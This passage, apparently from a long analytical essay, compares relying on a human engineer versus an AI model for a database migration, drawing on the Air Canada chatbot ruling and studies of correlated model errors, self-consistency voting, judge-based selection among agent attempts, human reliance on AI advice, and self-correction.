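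Responsibility also determines who pays for a loss, a question a Canadian tribunal has considered in a case about a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had said customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

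In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

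On this reasoning, the firm would be responsible for misleading a customer, and the customer would have the same claim whether the wrong answer came from the engineer or the model. But the claim was for negligence, which depends on a failure to take reasonable care, so a customer might recover nothing if the firm had tested its system properly.

The ruling is also a modest precedent. Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an email list on the law of obligations, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't deal with variation between runs.

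After a failure, the engineer can also apologize. *Beyond Bullshit*, a philosophical paper on chatbot apologies, argues that chatbots merely echo what people say when they apologize and are probably not the kind of moral agents that can apologize. An apology is useful to the firm because it gives some evidence that the person will act differently next time. A model's apology gives no such evidence, because the next run starts without it. The firm should therefore name a person who answers for the model's work and can change how the firm uses the model. This condition for using the model doesn't imply that it will fail more often than the engineer.

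### What a track record predicts

An employer who has seen the engineer handle a difficult migration will assume that the engineer can handle a simple one. The same inference is less safe for an AI, because AI systems sometimes fail tasks that people find easy. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) used standardized mathematics questions to test whether people make this inference anyway. Participants expected the AI to struggle with the questions that people find hard, and they revised their opinion of it on that basis. But the AI's performance was unrelated to how hard people found the questions.

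Suppose the model and the engineer each failed on 2 of 100 test migrations. The engineer failed on the two largest and most complex databases, so the firm knows when to bring in help. The model failed on a small customer list and a medium-sized archive, and nobody can see what they have in common. The firm can therefore better predict how the engineer will do on jobs outside the test, which is a good reason to keep the model closer to the kinds of work it was tested on. Within that range, the difference is a much weaker reason to trust the model less.

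A worker who admits to being unsure is also more useful than one who fails without warning. On one of their two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones no better than chance. The fingerprint examiners' difficulty ratings, by contrast, gave some indication of which decisions they would later change, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. An engineer who calls at midnight because something looks odd may prevent a loss that a confident agent would cause. If the firm's own tests show that the engineer is better at recognizing likely mistakes, that would justify trusting the engineer more, even if both succeed equally often.

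A model's record can also suddenly stop applying if the supplier updates or withdraws the model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had to use a newer model for the last of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. People usually change more slowly, though an engineer can resign, and the engineer's record doesn't apply to the replacement. A firm can reduce the problem by using a fixed version of a model and retesting before it accepts a new one.

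### What the firm can do only with the model

The firm can request five plans from the model on Thursday, compare them, and discard plan C before anyone touches a record. So even if the model's single attempts vary as much as a human's, the plans the firm finally uses may vary less. This helps only if the firm compares the plans, and it doesn't help with errors that every run repeats, such as leaving out the nightly billing program.

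The model's reliability is also quicker to measure. Because disguised retests take so long, the firm would have far fewer results for the engineer, so the engineer's 98% would be less certain than the model's. Suppose the firm is confident that the model fails 2% of the time, but its evidence about the engineer fits a failure rate of either 0% or 4%, each equally likely. For the next migration, the chance of failure is 2% with either one, so the extra precision makes no difference. Over 1,000 migrations, the model would fail about 20 times and the engineer either never or about 40 times. A firm that delegates a lot of work can therefore plan more safely for the model's failures.

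A model also doesn't get tired, which matters if the firm tested the engineer on weekday mornings and the migration starts at 2 a.m. on Sunday. If the retests included night work, the engineer's results already reflect fatigue. But models have comparable weaknesses. Server load can change their output, and their errors tend to become more erratic on long tasks.

Human variation mostly goes unrecorded, which is a sound reason not to trust the model less. It isn't a reason to trust the model more, because the engineer's unrecorded variation could be smaller than the model's. In this example the firm has measured both, so the argument favors neither.

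### A thousand cases at once

The engineer might plan ten migrations a year, while a popular model could plan migrations for a thousand firms in one weekend, so the same error rate can have very different consequences.

Suppose a thousand firms each rely on a different engineer, and each engineer independently has a 2% chance of making an error that loses the firm's records. The average number of failures is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4. Nearly always, between 10 and 35 firms would lose records. Now suppose all the firms use one model that gives them the same plan, which has a 2% chance of containing such an error. The average is still 20 failures, but either no firms lose records or all 1,000 do.

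Most real cases fall in between. If any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the number of failures among n cases is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where p is the error rate. With n = 1,000 and p = 2%, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between errors | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 |
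| 1 | 20 | 140 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two firms, more than triples the standard deviation. Some variation between runs therefore lowers the collective risk. If the model proposes plan C on a random 2% of runs, about 20 firms suffer. If its developer removes the randomness, the model might give every firm plan A or every firm plan C.

Variation has this benefit only if it doesn't raise the average error rate and it affects the steps where the model goes wrong. If every run forgets the nightly billing program, differences in how the runs copy the records don't protect anyone. Failures must also do more harm when they are concentrated than when they are scattered, as they clearly would if a thousand firms all needed the same few data recovery specialists on the same Sunday.

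However, a shared fault can be easier to stop. If ten firms went first and the other 990 waited to see the results, a shared fault would hit only those ten. The average number of failures would fall from 20 to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Going in stages does almost nothing against independent errors, because ten successful migrations don't make the eleventh any safer. A shared fault is therefore most dangerous when everyone acts at once, or when the damage takes months to appear.

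### Correlated errors and monoculture

When many organizations use the same decision system, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes it, institutions that share a model also share its errors, so they lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

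A screening program can make fewer mistakes than the recruiters it replaces and still leave more good candidates overlooked by every firm. Suppose recruiters at ten firms each overlook a good candidate with an unusual career 30% of the time, independently. A new program overlooks such candidates only 20% of the time, so every firm has a reason to switch. With the recruiters, the chance that all ten firms overlook the same candidate is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 170,000. If all ten switch and the program gives each the same result, they all overlook one such candidate in five.

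Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

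Random choice is a low baseline, because people and models alike choose some wrong answers more often than others. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of monoculture depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. The results from Kim, Garg and colleagues show that switching supplier won't make errors independent, but they don't show that a thousand engineers, many with similar training and the same manuals, would make independent errors. The same paper cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, but that work concerns creativity, not mistakes.

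Copies of one model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents forecast the answers to 50 questions and found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model. If errors have a correlation of r, then N forecasters are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones, so ten copies are worth about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone. Part of the correlation comes from the questions, since a hard one defeats every run. But it shows that the ordinary variation between runs removes only some of the shared risk. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and others in which changing the temperature or the prompt did not cure the sameness of one model's outputs.

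In a simulated job market, Kim, Garg and colleagues had up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75 to the 20th power) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of that is harmful, because competent firms filling the same job should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Peng and Garg argue that a shared model can help applicants on average, since those who receive several offers can choose between them.

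These points matter to a company that runs thousands of cases through one model, and to insurers and regulators, who have to consider what happens when many firms fail together. They give a firm with one migration no reason to prefer the engineer.

### Treating like cases alike

Suppose the migration causes an outage, and the firm lets either a clerk or the model decide who gets a refund. Two customers had the same contract and lost the same hours of service, but only one gets a refund. The customer who was refused can object even if both decisions were defensible, because nothing about the two cases explains the difference. A clerk who is generous on Monday and strict on Thursday gives customers the same grounds for complaint as a model that varies just as much between runs.

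In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl call consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement" for anyone who gives moral advice, though they acknowledge that people often fail to meet it. They asked ChatGPT in several separate conversations whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. They asked in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and varied the wording, so the result doesn't show how current models behave or how much answers to identical prompts would vary.

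A firm has less excuse for inconsistency when it uses a model. It may never discover that a clerk's mood affects refund decisions, but it can rerun a sample of cases through the model in an afternoon and see how often the answer changes. If it finds a problem, it can write a rule and have ordinary software apply it. A firm that still leaves the variation in place deserves more criticism than one with an inconsistent clerk, but that doesn't make the model's next answer less reliable than the clerk's.

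Fairness can conflict with the safety that comes from variation. If a firm handled 1,000 identical, valid claims with independent errors of 2%, about 20 customers would wrongly get nothing while the rest were paid. If a single fault with a 2% chance of occurring affected every claim, there would be a 98% chance that everyone was paid and a 2% chance that nobody was. The shared fault would treat customers equally, but the firm might refuse all 1,000 valid claims. The firm can avoid most of this conflict by choosing one rule, checking its results on a small batch, and then applying it to everyone. Differences in the technical steps of a migration don't raise this problem, because no customer is entitled to a particular order of copying.

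### How people react to inconsistent advisers

Experiments can show how people treat a machine that makes mistakes, but not how people should treat it. They still show where a manager's instincts are likely to be wrong.

In the closest test of variation between runs, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one. In interviews, some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of reliability. One thought the differing answers showed how knowledgeable the model was, though disagreement usually indicates nearly the opposite.

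People react more clearly to contradictions inside a single answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One answer, for example, said more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 604 people that varied contradiction and correctness separately. Participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones, while correctness had no clear effect.

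In Chen and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers in each group were correct, so a contradiction did not indicate whether an answer was right. Outside the experiment, it is sensible to distrust an answer that contradicts itself. But readers can only do this if they see the contradiction, and someone who runs a prompt once sees a single plan that may be coherent.

Krügel and colleagues gave each participant just one of ChatGPT's conflicting answers to a moral question, and it shifted their judgments in whichever direction it argued. The effect was about the same when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so it may overstate the effect on less attentive readers.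 *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT's advice generally influenced people about as much as an expert's, though it didn't affect every kind of decision.

When people see errors, they often judge machines more harshly than humans. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes experiments in which people abandoned an algorithmic forecaster more readily than a human one after identical mistakes, even though the algorithm was more accurate overall. This tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is a mistake if the aim is good forecasts. It is also far from universal. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* notes that giving people a little control over an algorithm, or showing them that it can learn, makes them more willing to use it.

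Participants in a study by Jones and colleagues discussed five reasoning questions with a human or AI adviser and learned the right answer after each one. An AI adviser that had been right on all four earlier questions changed people's minds on the last question 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right on only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

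One explanation Jones and colleagues offer is that people expect an AI to behave more predictably, so they rely more on its past behavior to predict what it will do. If so, participants were treating a mixed record as stronger evidence against a machine than against a person, which equal variation wouldn't justify. But nobody told participants whether their adviser was human, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often couldn't explain even a correct answer convincingly, so their correct answers may have earned them little trust.

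Feedback mattered more than the type of adviser. In an earlier experiment, participants who never learned the right answers took an AI's advice 48% of the time when it had always been wrong and 38% of the time when it had always been right. A firm that never checks the results of its migrations would be in much the same position as those participants, whether it relied on the model or the engineer.

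People may also react too little to errors they do see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. As failures increased, average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents, while the value of that chance, at the success rates participants had just seen, fell from 45 to 35 to 25 cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they would do as well. Failures on easy diagrams did not clearly lower bids more than failures on hard ones, even though failures on easy tasks make a tool's record harder to interpret.

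Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes research in which people judged machines mainly by results and other people more by their means and intentions. An engineer who deleted the old records early to free up disk space might get some sympathy that the model wouldn't. That can be a fair way to assign blame, but the records are lost either way, and good intentions make the next migration safer only if they make the engineer more careful.

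Across four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that seeing an AI make an error lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than seeing a human make a comparable error lowered their opinion of other humans. Participants seemed to think that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Their reaction has some basis in fact, although it looks like prejudice. Models share many of their errors, even across companies, so one model's failure on a migration is a good reason to test another model on the same job before relying on it.

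## Using repeated runs before acting on a plan

Once the firm has several plans for one migration, it can take a vote, have someone compare the plans and choose one, treat the disagreement as a reason to ask the engineer, rewrite the request, or approve one plan and require the model to follow it. Each option has drawbacks, and several do nothing about errors that every run repeats.

### Voting on short answers

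Voting suits questions with short answers, such as whether the new server has enough disk space. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and each run has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of n runs are right is

(number of ways to choose k runs from n) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With five runs at p = 0.8, exactly three are right 20.5% of the time, exactly four 41.0%, and all five 32.8%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures.

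| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Voting therefore makes a model that is usually right more accurate and one that is usually wrong less accurate. The last row assumes that all the wrong runs agree, as they must on a yes-or-no question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even for a model that is right 30% of the time, if its wrong answers differ. For example, if five runs are each right 40% of the time and no two wrong answers match, the right answer wins whenever at least two runs give it, which happens 66% of the time.

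Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made this a standard technique in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, had a model write 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. On school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. A vote among 40 solutions nearly always returns the answer the model would give most often over many more runs, so that answer must have been wrong on roughly a quarter of the problems. More runs would have done little for those, and 40 solutions take about 40 times as much computing as one.

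### Errors that every run shares

This gain is smaller when runs share errors. The scattered system described earlier has an 80% chance of solving any task, and a vote among five runs would raise that to 94%. The fixed system would stay at 80%, because all five runs fail on the same tasks.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error is the same from run to run. They gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and collected about 350 answers per question from each model. They measured error in powers of ten and averaged the answers on that scale. For the typical model, 91% of the variation in error came from its average error differing from question to question, which averaging more runs can't remove. Averaging 30 runs reduced the typical model's error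 by only 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Letting the runs discuss the question didn't help much. After three rounds in which each copy of a model saw the others' answers and could revise its own, the spread among answers had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had barely changed. A firm watching such a discussion might mistake growing agreement for growing accuracy. The models were fairly small, with their separate reasoning modes switched off, so a current model's gain could be quite different.

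### Averaging one person's estimates

People can also improve an estimate by making it twice. In 2008, the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people to guess facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), using a plan they had registered in advance.

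| Time between guesses | People | Squared error, first guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Averaging a person's two guesses gave 8% less error than the first guess alone in one group and 10% less in the other. Vul and Pashler had found that averaging helped more when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came immediately. The replication found this only when the average was compared with the second guess, not the first, so the value of waiting is uncertain. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) describe the benefit as similar to, but smaller than, that of averaging different people's guesses.

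These figures also give a rough idea of how much of the error came from scatter in each person's guesses. If a person's guesses vary independently around a usual answer, averaging two of them removes half the variance. With no delay between guesses, the mean squared error was 602 and averaging lowered it by 61, so the variance was about 122, or a fifth of the error. With a three-week delay, the share was nearly a third. These shares may be too high, because the researchers asked for a different second guess. Averaging more guesses from the same person would not remove the rest of the error.

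The firm could use this method with its engineer by asking on Tuesday, and again on Friday, how long the copying will take. It would use a little of the engineer's time and have to wait a few days.

### Why plans cannot simply be counted

A migration plan has no single final answer to count. If three runs all propose plan A but each version checks the copy differently, a reviewer could count one plan with three votes or three plans with one vote each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-consistency applies only where answers come from a fixed set. They suggest it could extend to open-ended text, given a good way to measure whether two outputs agree.

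Voting on each step separately is worse, because it can produce a plan that no run proposed. Suppose one run protects the records only by checking the copy, another only by keeping the old database for a month, and a third only by storing a backup in another building. Each safeguard appears in only one of the three plans, so a majority vote on each step removes them all.

The firm can still vote on narrower questions that come up in planning, such as whether the software can run on two databases at once. It shouldn't use a vote to settle whether a plan crosses a hard limit, because four safe plans don't make the fifth one safe. The fifth may also reveal a danger that the firm should rule out explicitly.

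### Comparing runs and choosing one

The firm can have a person or another model compare the plans and choose the best, instead of counting them. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. An agent attempted each of 361 tasks ten times, each on a separate copy of the computer. A model summarized what every action had changed, and a judge model read all ten summaries and picked one attempt. With GPT-5, this raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%.

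The judge did much better when it compared attempts side by side than when it scored each one separately. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which averaged 49.8%, side-by-side comparison reached 60.2%, while picking the highest-scoring attempt reached only 50.4%. On the 159 tasks where some GPT-5 attempts succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful one 78.4% of the time. Some of its errors came from missing small details, such as a minus sign, and others from preferring attempts with many visible steps to ones in which a short program did the whole job at once.

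Having a model choose among several attempts or actions doesn't always improve results. In *ReGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models chose among four of their own attempts at 89 command-line tasks. Compared with a single attempt, one OpenAI model's score rose from 41.6% to 54.0%, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 40.4% to 38.2%. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), an agent built on the older GPT-4o, working alone, averaged 48.7% on customer-service tasks. When a second model chose among five candidate actions, the average was 47.3% or 52.5%, depending on how the second model was configured.

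Ten attempts also cost ten times as much as one, or about $7.20 per task instead of $0.72 in the OSWorld test, plus the cost of summaries and judging. Each attempt needs its own copy of the starting state. The firm could rehearse on test copies, but it can't migrate the live database ten times and keep the best result.

An agent can compare possible actions before it takes any of them. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight candidates for each next step and a more capable model choose which one to carry out. On command-line tasks, four candidates raised the success rate of a large open model from 73.3% to 77.9% and that of a smaller one from 47.5% to 52.8%. The number of tasks that each model solved on all four attempts also rose. With this method, the models produced 3.6 to 8.7 times as much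 text as a single agent.

The larger model improved mostly because fewer of its attempts crashed or ran out of room for their transcripts. It still submitted wrong work on about 20% of attempts, with or without the selector. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that choosing step by step also tends to commit the agent to the plan it has already begun. If all four candidates for the next step delete the old records, the selector can only choose among deletions. The firm would do better to compare whole plans first and use step-by-step selection, if at all, only after approving one.

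### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

The firm could also let the model act only when enough runs agree, and send every other case to the engineer. For a yes-or-no question with five independent runs that are each right 80% of the time, the choice of threshold has these effects.

| Runs that must agree | Cases handled without a person | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 100% | 94.2% |
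| At least 4 of 5 | 74.4% | 99.1% |
| All 5 | 32.8% | 99.9% |

Requiring four of the five runs to match would prevent most of the mistakes but send about a quarter of the cases to the engineer. Requiring all five to match would send two thirds. But if the model always fails the same 20% of tasks in the same way, all five runs will agree every time, and no threshold will prevent those mistakes.

Real systems fall between these extremes. In Mehta's tests, variation between runs was some sign of wrong answers, but a weaker one for the more accurate models. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Majgaonkar and others in which longer and more variable runs of coding agents were often associated with failure.

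A related signal is whether the runs finish at all. Liang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 four times on each of 300 research questions, then gave a fresh run guidance drawn from those attempts. When all four had submitted an answer, right or wrong, the fresh run was correct 98% of the time. When none had, it was correct 6.7% of the time. That second group contained 30 questions but accounted for about 28 of the fresh run's 35 failures, so a person who took over those 30 would have handled most of the questions the model failed. This signal is harder to use for plans, because a model can nearly always write one.

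The engineer needs to see only differences in quality or risk, and any plan that crosses a hard limit, even if only one run proposes it. Five runs without problems are still weak reassurance, because they will usually miss a rare plan.

### Clarifying the request and learning from earlier runs

Runs sometimes disagree because the request is unclear, and the remedy is then to rewrite it. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tried to separate the effects of unclear instructions and variable planning. They noted that a GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of the same 361 OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten.

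In the main experiments, the researchers ran each task three times and recorded the share of tasks that succeeded every time (pass^3). They first rewrote the instructions to state exactly what the grading program would check. The original instruction "Make Times New Roman the default Font", for instance, could refer to one document or to every future document. To reduce variation in planning, they then compared each task's successful and failed runs, used the comparison to write advice and a plan, and gave both to the agent for three new runs. They did this twice.

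| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified, plus advice from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, plus a second round of advice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clarification helped all three models. GPT-5's success rate on single attempts rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, almost as much as its rate of succeeding on all three runs (pass^3), so clearer instructions raised its overall success more than its consistency. Advice from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect that the summaries of Claude's runs were incomplete because it often worked by writing code, whose effects don't show on the screen.

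In another test, after each failure, a model playing the user explained what was wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times. This brought pass^3 to 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. When the agents were told only that they had failed, the figures were 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%.

These gains probably overstate what the firm would get. When the researchers wrote the clarifications, they could see the grading program and knew which earlier runs had succeeded. Some of their changes matched the program's quirks instead of the user's wishes. One user asked for five addresses, but the rewritten request asked for three because a faulty grader accepted only three. The firm has neither kind of information, but it knows how much downtime its customers will accept and can put that in the prompt. In the test of financial advice, a single clarifying question likewise prevented most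 of the effect of a client's mistaken answer.

Liang and colleagues had a model attempt a task four times, write guidance based on those attempts without being told which had succeeded, and then start afresh with that guidance. Across four benchmarks, the average success rate rose by 9.9 percentage points for the OpenAI model and 8.8 for Claude, at about five times the cost of a single attempt. The gains were largest when only some of the four attempts had succeeded. When all four had failed, the guidance rarely helped much.

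One of their cases resembles plan C. The task was to recover a damaged database, and one early attempt opened the database before backing it up and lost a file it needed. The next run received guidance to back up both files first, and it recovered all 11 records. A firm could learn from a failed rehearsal in the same way, provided it rehearsed on a copy.

### Holding the model to one plan

The firm might prefer to remove the variation with batch-invariant computation and a fixed seed. This makes every run identical, but it doesn't correct errors in the plan. For example, planner R's estimates for the 10-hour copying job discussed earlier averaged 12 hours, with a variance of 4.

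| How the firm uses R | Bias squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new estimate each time | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The average of five new estimates | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| One estimate, chosen at random and reused | 8 on average | 0 | 8 |

Reusing one estimate removes the variation between runs, but it keeps R's bias and repeats any error particular to that estimate. If the firm happened to choose R's highest estimate, 15 hours, it would be 5 hours out every time. Averaging R's estimates reduces the error from variation between runs but not the bias.

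Evidence from agents is mixed too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three smaller models deterministic by using a temperature of zero and batch-invariant computation. Pass^3 rose for two of them, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Giving each model one plan to reuse, written before it had tried the task, didn't bring consistent gains either. Nobody had checked those plans, so the test didn't measure the effect of approving a good plan before reusing it.

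Before approving plan A, the engineer can confirm that it covers the nightly billing program and reject any early deletion. This reduces bias as well as variance, but it takes an expert's time, and someone or something must also compare the model's actions with the approved plan on Saturday night.

Following the plan too rigidly can also cause problems, because conditions can change between approval and execution. In the same study, changes to the desktop that didn't affect the tasks, such as a different wallpaper and icon style, lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. A change that does affect the task, such as a colleague renaming a table, could make an approved step fail or do harm. The firm can let the model adjust minor steps but require it to stop and ask before it changes the order of checking, switching and deleting.

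### When variety is worth keeping

Different plans from repeated runs are most useful while the firm is still comparing options and has done nothing irreversible. If the firm runs the model only once, it won't see other plans the model might have proposed.

However, many different answers don't help if they are all wrong for the same reason. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among estimates. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, raising the temperature changed the error of a group of runs by only about 1%.

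Using different models can help more than rerunning one. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of models discuss four kinds of problem, including sports forecasts and the detection of hidden malicious behavior by an AI agent. Discussion reduced error in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with groups made from each model alone, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

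Adding a weaker model can lower the quality of the final choice. In the OSWorld test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a judge to select among four attempts per task, and got a 69.9% success rate when all four were by Claude Opus 4.5. Replacing two of those attempts with two by GPT-5 raised the rate to 71.6%. When the two replacements were by GPT-5 Mini instead, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved rose from 74.5% to 75.6%, but the success rate fell from 69.9% to 66.0% because the judge didn't always pick the better attempt.

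## Testing whether a system corrects its own mistakes

Comparing several plans on Thursday helps the firm choose a good one, but on Saturday night the agent does the work in a single run. If that run goes wrong at two in the morning, the firm depends on the agent to catch the mistake. We value this ability in people because an engineer who often mistypes a command but always catches it before pressing Enter is safer than one who mistypes less often and never notices.

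Self-correction means noticing and fixing one's own mistake without being told where it is and without damaging what was right. A system can do one of these things well and another badly, so the firm has to test them separately.

### The parts of self-correction

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction on mathematics problems into three tasks: judging whether a solution contains an error, finding the first wrong step, and producing a solution with the right answer. Someone who delegates real work also needs the system to leave correct work alone, and to stop or ask when it can't fix an error.

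| Ability | What it would look like in the migration |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent sees that the old server has 50,000 customers and the new one 49,000 |
| Locating | It traces the missing 1,000 to a copying job that timed out |
| Repairing | It copies the missing records and counts again |
| Leaving correct work alone | It doesn't change the 49,000 records that arrived safely |
| Stopping or asking | If it can't read the missing records, it leaves both servers as they are and calls the engineer |

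The remedy depends on whether the system fails to find its errors or fails to fix them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tyen and others in which models could fix an error once they were given its location but couldn't find it themselves. A firm with such a model would gain more from a program that points out mismatched records than from better instructions on fixing them.

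An agent can also notice a mistake several steps before it recovers from it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field while searching for a flight. It recognized the problem one step later but took three more steps to get back to the airline's page. A pass-or-fail score for the whole task would not have recorded the mistake or how long the agent took to notice it and recover.

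### When a second look helps

A reviewer who finds many mistakes can still do more harm than good by "fixing" things that were right. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review, b the share of right answers that the review spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy after the review is then

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose 80% of a model's plans are acceptable and a review repairs 30% of the bad ones. If the review spoils 5% of the good plans, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82%. If it spoils 10% of them, accuracy falls to 78%. The review breaks even when the fraction of good plans it spoils is b = (1 − a)c ÷ a, where a is the initial accuracy and c is the fraction of bad plans it repairs. Here b is 7.5%. This break-even rate falls quickly as initial accuracy rises.

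| Accuracy before the review | Share of good plans the review can spoil before it does net harm (c = 30%) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 98% | 0.6% |

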